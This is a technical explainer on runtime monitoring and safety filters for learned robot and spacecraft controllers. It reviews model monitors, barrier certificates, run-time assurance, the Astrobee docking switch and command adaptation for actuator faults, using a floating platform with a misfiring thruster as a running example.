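Suppose the car is moving at 10 m/s and the controller commands an acceleration of 2 m/s² for one second. The car should reach 12 m/s and travel 11 metres. If it reaches only 11 m/s, the motion doesn't fit the equations, and the model monitor reports a violation. The engine may be weak or the road may be steep, but either way the proof no longer covers the car's motion.

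Fulton and Platzer prove that the controller stays safe, even while learning, as long as every allowed command produces motion that fits the model. A theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, confirms that the model is safe. A second tool derives the monitors from the proof, which avoids mistakes in translating the mathematics by hand. The monitors can raise false alarms, but the guarantee holds if they report no violation.

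Like a residual test, the model monitor compares predicted with measured motion. Engineers set a residual test's threshold to allow for normal noise, but they set a model monitor's threshold to allow whatever variation the proof covers. Almost no real measurement would satisfy the exact equations above, so engineers would have to prove safety for a range of motions.

The choice of range determines which faults the monitor can detect. Suppose an engineer proves that the platform stays below its speed limit if no pulse changes its speed by more than 1.2 cm/s. A missing pulse is within that limit, so the monitor would not react. A proof that the platform holds its position would also need to assume that each pulse has a minimum effect, and a missing pulse would violate that assumption.

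When the model monitor reports a violation, Fulton and Platzer's controller may try any command, including those not proven safe, because the proofs hold only for a model that no longer fits. In a second version, the controller learns to return to conditions that the model describes. A policy with fixed weights could not learn in this way, so the violation would serve as an alarm.

The method was tested on a simulated car that follows another car. In an accurate model, the method's controller did not crash from any of 12,848 starting states, while a conventional learning controller crashed from 82% of them after the same 100,000 training steps. The proof ruled out crashes but not falling too far behind the other car, which the safe controller did from 96% of the starting states.

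Fulton and Platzer then shifted the distance between the cars by two units with a 5% probability, which broke the assumptions of the proof. After the same amount of training, the controller crashed from five starting states. They attribute these crashes to actuator faults.

### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate is a function that limits how a machine can approach an unsafe state. In one common form, the function $B$ is positive or zero at every starting state and negative at every unsafe one. Wherever $B$ is not negative, it must also satisfy

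$$\frac{dB}{dt} + B \ge 0.$$

The closer $B$ is to zero, the more slowly it is allowed to fall. For example, $B$ could be the platform's distance from the edge of its workspace. The platform may then approach the edge at up to 40 cm/s when it is 40 cm away, but at only 10 cm/s when it is 10 cm away. If the policy always obeys this limit, the platform never crosses the edge.

For complicated machines, researchers often train a neural network to act as $B$. The network learns from a limited number of states, so it may break the conditions in others. In *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024) therefore monitor the certificate $B$ along with the machine. Their monitor flags every state in which the machine is unsafe or $B$ breaks one of its conditions. They then retrain both the policy and $B$ on the flagged states.

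The test used a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. The drone's policy was trained jointly with its certificate. Before the repair, the drone was safe 93.99% of the time. Retraining on unsafe states alone raised this to 96.61%, and adding the states where the certificate failed raised it to 99.13%. Adding those states helped because the certificate can fail before the drone reaches an unsafe state.

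However, the condition on how fast $B$ may fall would make a poor alarm. Before the repair, it held only 45% of the time, although the drone was safe 94% of the time. After the repair, it held 91% of the time, so an alarm that sounded at every violation would still be on for about a tenth of the flight.

In Yu and colleagues' second test, a simulated ship already avoided collisions almost all the time, but its certificate often failed. The problem was in the certificate, so they repaired it without changing the policy. They also built a monitor that estimates how soon a violation could occur. In the example runs they plot, the certificate gave a warning before the machine became unsafe. They do not report a false-alarm rate or guarantee that a repaired policy is safe.

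### Testing at every step without extra false alarms

A small chance of a false alarm per test adds up when a monitor repeats the test at every step. Engineers can compensate by raising the threshold, but they need to know in advance how many tests the monitor will run and how the results are related.

*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (October 2026) avoids this problem by treating the evidence as a gambler's money. Its barrier function runs in the opposite direction to the one above. The function's value is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and its expected value must never rise from one step to the next. If the certificate is valid, the chance of ever becoming unsafe is at most the function's starting value, so a starting value of 0.04 means a risk of at most 4%.

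The monitor starts with an evidence score of $M = 1$ and bets at each step that the barrier will rise:

$$M_{t+1} = M_t\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[B(x_{t+1}) - B(x_t)]\big).$$

The size of the bet, $\lambda_t$, can depend only on what has already happened. If the certificate is valid, each bet is fair or unfavourable, so the score should not grow on average. A gambler who starts with 1 dollar in such a game has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10 dollars, however long the game lasts. The monitor can therefore check the score at every step and raise an alarm when it reaches 10, with at most a 10% chance of a false alarm in the whole run.

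The simplest bet is the largest one allowed, $\lambda_t = 1/B(x_t)$. With this bet, the score equals the current barrier value divided by the starting value. If the barrier falls from 0.04 to 0.01 and then rises to 0.16, the score ends at 4, which is too low for an alarm. A monitor that did not bet during the fall would end with a score of 16.

The method comes close to this by betting only when recent changes point upwards. In tests on two simulated systems with invalid certificates and a 5% limit on false alarms, its alarm rate exceeded 5% for about 80% of the starting states, compared with 18% to 24% of the starting states for the simplest bet.

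The guarantee applies only if the certificate is valid. A learned certificate can be invalid even on a healthy machine, and the resulting alarms would not count as false. The limit on false alarms also applies to each run separately. With a 5% limit and runs of just over a minute, the platform could have a false alarm about every 20 minutes on average without breaking the guarantee.

### Six faults on a simulated robot arm

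The researchers also tested the monitor on $\pi_{0.5}$, the robot-arm policy from the progress-probe study. The simulated tasks were opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. A run counted as unsafe if the arm left a box-shaped workspace. They trained one barrier per task on 20 healthy runs and kept it fixed.

They then introduced six faults. Three rotated the horizontal movement command by 90, 137 or 180 degrees. A fourth combined the 90-degree rotation with an actuator dead zone, in which small commands produced no movement. The last two pushed the hand with a steady force. An alarm stopped the arm. The table gives the number of runs out of 30 in each condition.

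| Condition | Unsafe without the stop | Alarms | Unsafe with the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 90° rotation | 12 | 24 | 2 |
| 137° rotation | 15 | 25 | 5 |
| 180° rotation | 24 | 25 | 5 |
| 90° rotation and dead zone | 12 | 24 | 0 |
| 10 N force | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| 25 N force | 20 | 24 | 7 |

Across the 180 faulty runs, the stop reduced the number of unsafe runs from 83 to 19. In many of the remaining unsafe runs, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, or about two seconds, which was too fast for the evidence to build up.

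To get earlier alarms, the researchers used a threshold that starts at 3.7 and rises to 10. This weakens the guarantee by raising the limit on the chance of a false alarm in each run from 10% to 27%. A constant threshold of 10 would have kept the stronger guarantee but left 40 runs unsafe. None of the 30 healthy runs had a false alarm, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%.

The dead zone is the closest of these faults to a missing thruster pulse, but the researchers tested it only in combination with the 90-degree rotation. The rotation alone caused as many alarms as the two faults together, so the results do not show whether the monitor would detect a dead zone. The monitor would probably miss the misfire on the platform. Once the platform has settled 2 cm from its mark, a barrier based on position and speed no longer tends to rise, so evidence of the fault doesn't build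 up.

The barrier also uses 134 measurements from the simulator, including the exact positions of objects. A real robot would have to estimate many of these.

Stopping the faulty arm did not help it complete its tasks. It completed 12 of 180 runs without the stop and 10 with it. The researchers then used three extra runs for each task and fault to estimate how the faulty arm moved in response to commands, and corrected the policy's commands to match. With this correction, the arm completed 101 runs and left the workspace in one. The method suits a steady change, such as a rotated command, but it would not fix a thruster that fails at random, because no correction to the command can make the valve open.

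### What monitoring costs

*Evaluating Runtime Monitoring for Reinforcement Learning-Based Flight Control* (Zubyk, 2026), a master's thesis, uses three useful measures for judging a monitor of this kind: how well the aircraft comply with the safety rules, how often they complete the mission and how much computing the monitor adds. Zubyk tests simulated aircraft flying between waypoints in normal and disturbed conditions, and describes a trade-off between autonomous performance and assurance. Compliance alone would be misleading, because a monitor could achieve full compliance by grounding every aircraft.

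The other studies suggest that these checks take little computing time but can have a larger effect on performance. The barrier monitor takes 0.43 milliseconds per step, while the robot arm has 50 milliseconds between commands. In a calm test by Beirami and Islam, the F-16 took 2.3 seconds to settle at a new speed without their safeguard and 6.3 seconds with it.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation. An exception is Schirmer's dissertation, *Specifying Monitors for Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which tests monitors built from written specifications in real drone flights. Schirmer reports that the monitors effectively safeguarded both the drones' operation and their machine-learning components.

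### Someone has to think of the rule

Explicit rules have practical advantages over anomaly scores. When the platform breaks the pulse rule, the operator knows which requirement failed, by how much and after which command. Engineers can also review the rule before the machine runs, and they don't need examples of the fault to write it. But someone first had to realise that a thruster might fail while the platform stayed on its mark. If the engineers had considered only position and speed, the misfiring platform would have satisfied their rules.

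Like a residual test, the pulse rule cannot reveal a dead thruster that the policy never uses. A second rule could require every thruster to fire at least once an hour, but someone would have to anticipate the need for that rule too.

Simulation can help engineers find which rules they need. Zhang and colleagues studied a simulated car that must stay between two boundaries and below a speed limit. Its learned controller met both requirements under normal conditions, but when the simulator changed how strongly the car responded to steering and speed commands, the car crossed a boundary.

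The method searches for the smallest change that makes the controller break a written requirement. One search tries different strengths of response, and another looks for a run that breaks the requirement at each strength. Engineers could use the results to retrain the controller or to build a monitor for the dangerous range. The search covers only the settings they choose to vary. If they vary steering strength but never make a command fail at random, they will not discover that kind of fault.

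## What should happen after an alarm?

Suppose the monitor on the floating platform reports that one thruster is misfiring. Shutting off all eight thrusters could be unsafe, because nothing would then counter the steady push of 0.01 N on the platform. It is already 2 cm from its mark, so it would pass its 5 cm limit within eight seconds. After about 45 seconds it would have drifted a metre and be moving at 4.5 cm/s.

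A robot arm with brakes on its joints can stop after an alarm. Many other machines still need a working controller, and which one to use depends on what has failed and on how disruptive a false alarm would be.

| Response | What must still work | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the machine | Brakes, or a place where it can rest without power | An interrupted task and the time to restart |
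| Hand over to a fallback controller | The sensors, the switch and enough actuator force for the fallback | Usually poorer performance until the policy takes over again |
| Filter the policy's commands | The sensors and the filter's model of what each command does | A needless change to some commands |
| Adapt the commands or the policy | The diagnosis, and enough force to compensate | Wrong commands on a healthy machine |

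The harm from correcting a fault that does not exist is easy to underestimate. If the monitor misdiagnoses a healthy thruster as having lost half its force, the software might double the length of every pulse. Each pulse would then change the platform's speed by 2 cm/s, and the platform would coast about 5 cm back and forth between pulses instead of 1.25 cm.

### Astrobee's first docking attempt

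In the May 2025 test aboard the International Space Station, Astrobee's software handed control from the learned policy to the robot's standard controller midway through a docking attempt. A companion paper, *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment* (Stewart, Chapin and colleagues, 2025), describes the training. The policy receives the robot's velocities and its errors in position and orientation. It had to fit in less than 1 MB of memory on the robot's control board, so the network has only two hidden layers of 64 units each.

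The reward rises as the robot approaches its target and falls when it moves fast. Training used 10,000 simulated robots at a time and a curriculum of 22 increasingly difficult levels. In the first level, the target was always half a metre away. Later levels varied the target's position and orientation and changed the robot's 9.1 kg mass by up to 1.5 kg. A simulated robot moved up a level after keeping its reward above a threshold for 16 seconds. The curriculum did not include weak or dead fans.

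In simulation, the policy that later flew on the real robot came within 10 cm and 20 degrees of its target 92.0% of the time, compared with 9.8% for a policy trained without the curriculum. A third policy, trained with much larger changes in mass, reached 95.4% but never ran on the real robot.

The policy used in the flight missed its target in 8% of simulated runs with perfect hardware. If each of the flight's eight manoeuvres had the same chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure would be 49%. This is only a rough guide, because most of the flight manoeuvres were simpler than the simulated ones, but one failed attempt is not strong evidence of a hardware fault.

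Before the flight, the team tested the policy on an identical robot that floated on air bearings over a granite table. The policy moved the robot 0.3 metres forward, but the robot also drifted sideways and turned. Chapin and colleagues accepted this because the final errors were within Astrobee's normal limits for success, although the standard controller had been more accurate in simulation. A threshold on position error has to allow for the policy's drift, so a small fault could go unnoticed.

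The flight test lasted about seven minutes. The robot undocked by moving half a metre, turned 20 degrees one way and 20 degrees back, moved another half metre, and flew to a point in front of the dock. Its first docking attempt failed. It returned to that point and docked on its second attempt, during a loss of signal.

The undocking fell slightly short of half a metre but was within the accepted error. The two turns are weaker evidence of good control. If the 20-degree tolerance used in simulation also applied in flight, a robot that did not turn at all would have been on the borderline of passing.

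During the failed attempt, the robot detected that its position error had passed the threshold set for the policy. The software automatically switched to the standard controller, which held the robot in place until a human operator started the second attempt. This simple threshold worked well, and it didn't require a list of faults, an understanding of the neural network, an operator who reacted in time, or a working radio link.

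The switch could not show why the position error had grown. This error is the difference between where the robot should be and where its software estimates it to be, so several causes could have triggered the switch.

| Possible cause | Would the standard controller help? |
|---|---|
| The policy commanded the wrong force | Yes, because it replaces the policy |
| The position estimate was wrong | Perhaps not, because it uses the same estimate |
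| A fan delivered too little force | Only if the remaining force was sufficient |
| Something pushed the robot off course | Only if it could counter the push |

Chapin and colleagues suspect a problem with the position estimate, possibly related to the station's movement, but they could not establish the cause from their data. The switch to the standard controller replaced only the software that calculates force and torque, so if a fan had failed, the standard controller would have had to use the same fan. A lasting fan failure seems less likely because the robot docked soon afterwards.

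A monitor could narrow down the cause by comparing the commanded force with an accelerometer reading. If the two agreed while the position estimate jumped, the estimate would be the likely problem. If they disagreed, an engineer should check the fans.

### Run-time assurance

Astrobee's switch is an example of run-time assurance, an architecture that monitors a controller and overrides its commands when they threaten to violate a safety limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes two main forms. One switches to a backup controller, and the other is a filter that passes safe commands unchanged and replaces each unsafe one with the closest safe command.

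Both treat the main controller as a black box, so engineers can run a neural network they cannot fully verify and concentrate on verifying the smaller safety system. They don't have to repeat that verification each time they retrain the network.

The safety system has to act while a recovery is still possible. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but can no longer brake in time. A monitor can either use a safe region that engineers calculated in advance or simulate the recovery at every step to check that it still works. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) combines each kind of monitor with switching and with filtering, and compares the computing time of all four combinations on a simulated docking task with speed limits.

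Engineers must also decide when the main controller gets control back. An unlatched system returns it as soon as the danger signal disappears, while a latched system waits for a separate condition, such as an operator's approval. Latching is usually better for an intermittent fault, because an unlatched switch triggered by single failed pulses would return control whenever the platform's thruster happened to work.

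Hobbs and colleagues' main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on the F-16 fighter. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out during a hard turn and the aircraft went into a dive. The system rolled the wings level and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Its designers ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. False alarms were a major reason for this ranking. One pilot said that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, which would leave them without its protection. The designers measured when pilots would begin a recovery and set the system to act later than that, with less than 1.5 seconds to spare.

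They also required that the system not start a recovery if a subsystem it depends on has failed. Otherwise, a faulty navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. This rule makes sense with a pilot on board, but a robot without a crew needs another response when a fault has disabled its safety system.

Aviation has a standard for this architecture, ASTM F3269, which covers run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the first version was based on switching, and the second allowed for filters. The standard also discusses designs with several recovery controllers, which could include separate ones for avoiding the ground, other aircraft and no-fly zones. An engineer could add one for a damaged actuator, but would have to show that it works with the force still available.

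Some designs include a failure monitor that prevents the safety system from acting on a broken or outdated sensor signal. This monitor does not protect against actuator faults, which affect the commands going out, so the safety system can still fail when its sensors work perfectly.

### A filter assumes that its commands work

A common type of filter solves a small optimisation problem at every step:

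$$\min_u \lVert u-u_{\text{policy}}\rVert^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)+\alpha(h(x))\ge 0.$$

Here $u_{\text{policy}}$ is the policy's command and $u$ is the command the filter sends instead. The function $f$ describes how the machine moves without a command, and $g$ the effect of a command. The constraint is the barrier condition described earlier, where $h(x)$ is the barrier function and $\alpha(h)$ limits how fast $h$ may fall.

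The calculation assumes that the actuator delivers $u$. If it delivers only $su$, the machine's real motion is

$$f(x)+g(x)\,s\,u,$$

and the safety condition can fail although the filter has calculated that it holds.

Suppose a filter must keep the platform inside its workspace, and the platform approaches the edge at its speed limit of 5 cm/s. A healthy thruster can decelerate it at 0.1 m/s² and stop it in 1.25 cm, so a filter that intervenes as late as possible starts braking at that distance. If the thruster has lost half its force, stopping takes 2.5 cm, and the platform crosses the edge at 3.5 cm/s. If the thruster is dead, the platform crosses at 5 cm/s.

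The filter receives new measurements during the braking, but they don't help. They show that the platform is still moving too fast, and the filter is already commanding full thrust.

Braking earlier would help. A filter designed for half the normal thrust would start braking 2.5 cm from the edge, which would restrict the platform's movement very little. In a narrow passage, the same precaution could rule out many useful movements. Hobbs and colleagues describe filters that allow for a bounded range of disturbances, and engineers could include a limited loss of thrust in that range. A completely dead thruster would need a different solution, such as braking with another thruster.

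The filter could also use the monitor's diagnosis. If a residual test estimates that half the thrust remains, a filter that simulates its recovery manoeuvre can use the new value immediately. A filter that relies on a safe region calculated in advance would have to recalculate it or switch to one prepared for that fault. Either way, the estimate has to arrive before the platform reaches the last point where it can brake safely.

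### Filters on flying hardware

Dunlap and colleagues tested a filter of this type with their spacecraft-inspection policies in a laboratory, using quadrotor drones that imitated the spacecraft's motion. The filter relied on an acceleration of up to 0.078 m/s² to avoid a collision. The thrusters on the 12 kg spacecraft push with up to 1 N along each axis, so a healthy thruster can provide 0.083 m/s². A thruster that lost more than about 6% of its force could no longer provide that 0.078 m/s².

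The researchers did not test a thruster fault, but smaller differences between the model and the real machine caused problems. In one test, they deliberately used a controller that steered the spacecraft into its target, and the filter had to keep the two at least 10 metres apart. At first, the filter received only the simulated position. The simulated spacecraft stayed outside the limit, but the drone following it sometimes crossed it.

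Dunlap and colleagues then gave the filter the drone's measured position. This time both the simulated spacecraft and the drone crossed the limit, but the filter kept them near it and stopped the controller from steering on to the centre of the target. They suggest that a filter designed to allow for disturbances could prevent this.

When a learned policy controlled the spacecraft, the filter often intervened to enforce the speed limits. As a result, the spacecraft used less fuel but no longer inspected every point. A filter that intervenes only near a limit can still interfere a lot with the task if the policy spends much of its time there.

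A fault monitor has to use the filter's commands too. If the policy orders a pulse and the filter cancels it, the platform will not speed up. A monitor that predicts the motion from the policy's original command would report a misfire, even though the thruster correctly followed the command it received.

### Correcting commands for a weak motor

Adapting a policy's commands can keep it useful when the fault has a steady, predictable effect. Sagar and Senanayake (2026) tested this in *Test-Time Adaptation of Manipulation Policies Under Actuator Degradation*, using robot arms whose motors weaken as they heat up, draw too much current or lose voltage. Most of their policies learned from demonstrations, but the method changes only the commands, so it could also be used with a policy trained by reinforcement learning.

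A small network reads the policy's command, the arm's state, and the motors' temperature, current and voltage. For each part of the command, $a$, it calculates a gain $\gamma$ and an offset $\delta_a$:

$$a_{\text{corrected}}=\text{clip}(\gamma a+\delta_a,\,-1,\,1).$$

The "clip" keeps the command within its allowed range. When all the motor readings are normal, the gain is fixed at 1 and the offset at 0, so the policy's command passes through unchanged. This is a sensible protection against false alarms, but a faulty temperature sensor could still trigger an unnecessary correction.

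The researchers trained the network on demonstrations of healthy movements. For each movement, they simulated different motor readings, calculated how much force the motors would lose, and taught the network to increase the command accordingly. In the most realistic simulated test, they changed how the motors responded to heat, current and voltage, so the model the network had learned from was partly wrong.

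| Test | Success without correction | Success with correction |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated arms with a different motor response | 25.6% | 31.8% |
| Real arm, cool | 100% | 100% |
| Real arm, hot shoulder | 75% | 85% |
| Real arm, hot shoulder and wrist | 70% | 85% |

These gains are promising but uncertain. The 95% interval for the simulated gain runs from −0.1 to 11.2 percentage points, just including zero. Dividing each command by the share of force expected to remain, with no trained network, achieved 30.6%, almost as much as the network. On the real arm, each figure comes from 20 attempts, so the improvements are two and three extra successes.

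The correction sometimes reduced the success rate. For one policy that lifted a block, it raised success from 40% to 65% when the motors were hot but lowered it from 45% to 40% when the voltage was low. An operator who knew only that the average gain was positive might switch the correction on in conditions where it reduces success.

A correction cannot raise a command above the motor's limit. Suppose the limit is 1 and a faulty motor delivers half of what is commanded. If the policy commands 0.8, the motor delivers 0.4. Full compensation would require a command of 1.6, but the largest allowed command is 1, which delivers 0.5.

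This method would not fix the platform's misfire. A valve that sticks half the time could leave the temperature, current and voltage normal, so the network would not change anything. Doubling the pulses would also be a poor remedy, because every pulse that worked would push the platform too hard. The controller would do better to repeat a missing pulse or use another thruster that pushes in the same direction.

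An adaptive controller can also learn the correction from motion. In another simulated comparison, Sagar and Senanayake tested one that compared each command with the arm's response. It raised success by an average of 15.5 percentage points across seven types of stress, while their own method raised it by 18.3. The results varied enough between runs that the difference may not be meaningful. The adaptive controller received its feedback directly from the simulator, so it might do worse with real sensors.

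### When is it better to keep going?

A satellite usually responds to a fault by entering safe mode, suspending its mission until operators resolve the problem. An Earth-imaging satellite can lose many images this way. *Enhancing Fault Resilience in RL-Based Satellite Autonomous Task Scheduling* (Nagano and Schaub, 2025) therefore studies whether a learned policy can keep working with a damaged reaction wheel.

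Their policy decides whether the satellite should photograph one of the next 32 targets, charge its battery or slow down its reaction wheels. The simulated satellite has four wheels but needs only three to fully control its orientation. The faults include a wheel that no longer responds, limited power, extra friction and a broken speed sensor. A run lasts three orbits, or almost five hours, and fails if the battery runs out or a wheel reaches its maximum speed.

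Nagano and Schaub compared policies trained with these faults, including some that received a signal showing which wheel was faulty. Training with faults substantially improved performance when a wheel stopped responding. For milder faults, adding the fault signal helped further without reducing performance on a healthy satellite. Here the alarm is an input to the policy instead of an instruction to stop. The policy then depends on the alarm being correct, which the researchers assumed.

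They also warn that a policy trained on many faults may adapt too much to the common ones and neglect rare but critical ones. Safe mode therefore remains useful for faults that training did not cover, as long as the satellite can still point its solar panels at the Sun.

A fallback controller may be less safe than a policy that is already handling a fault. In the *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* tests with altered rotor thrust, for example, switching from the learned policy to the conventional controller would have made matters worse. Engineers should test the fallback with the same faults as the policy before deciding which one should be in control after an alarm.

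The number of false alarms matters just as much. Suppose the platform uses the sensitive pulse monitor, which raises a false alarm about every eight hours, and a valve starts to misfire once in 1,000 hours. Over those 1,000 hours there would be about 125 false alarms and one real fault, so more than 99% of alarms would be false. Stopping after every alarm would be hard to justify.

The platform can instead hold its position while it checks the thruster with test pulses, each followed by an opposing one. With the 16-pulse average described earlier, the test would wrongly confirm about 0.75 false alarms in 1,000 hours and would usually confirm the real misfire. Only a little over half of the confirmed alarms would then be real. With 32 test pulses, about 97% would be real, assuming independent, normally distributed errors. The 32 pulses take about half a minute at one per second.

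Once the test confirms the misfire, the platform can safely keep holding its position, since it is still only 2 cm from its mark. It should not start docking or approach the edge of its workspace unless another thruster can brake it. If it is already docking, it should back away before running the test, because half a minute is too long to wait beside something it could hit.
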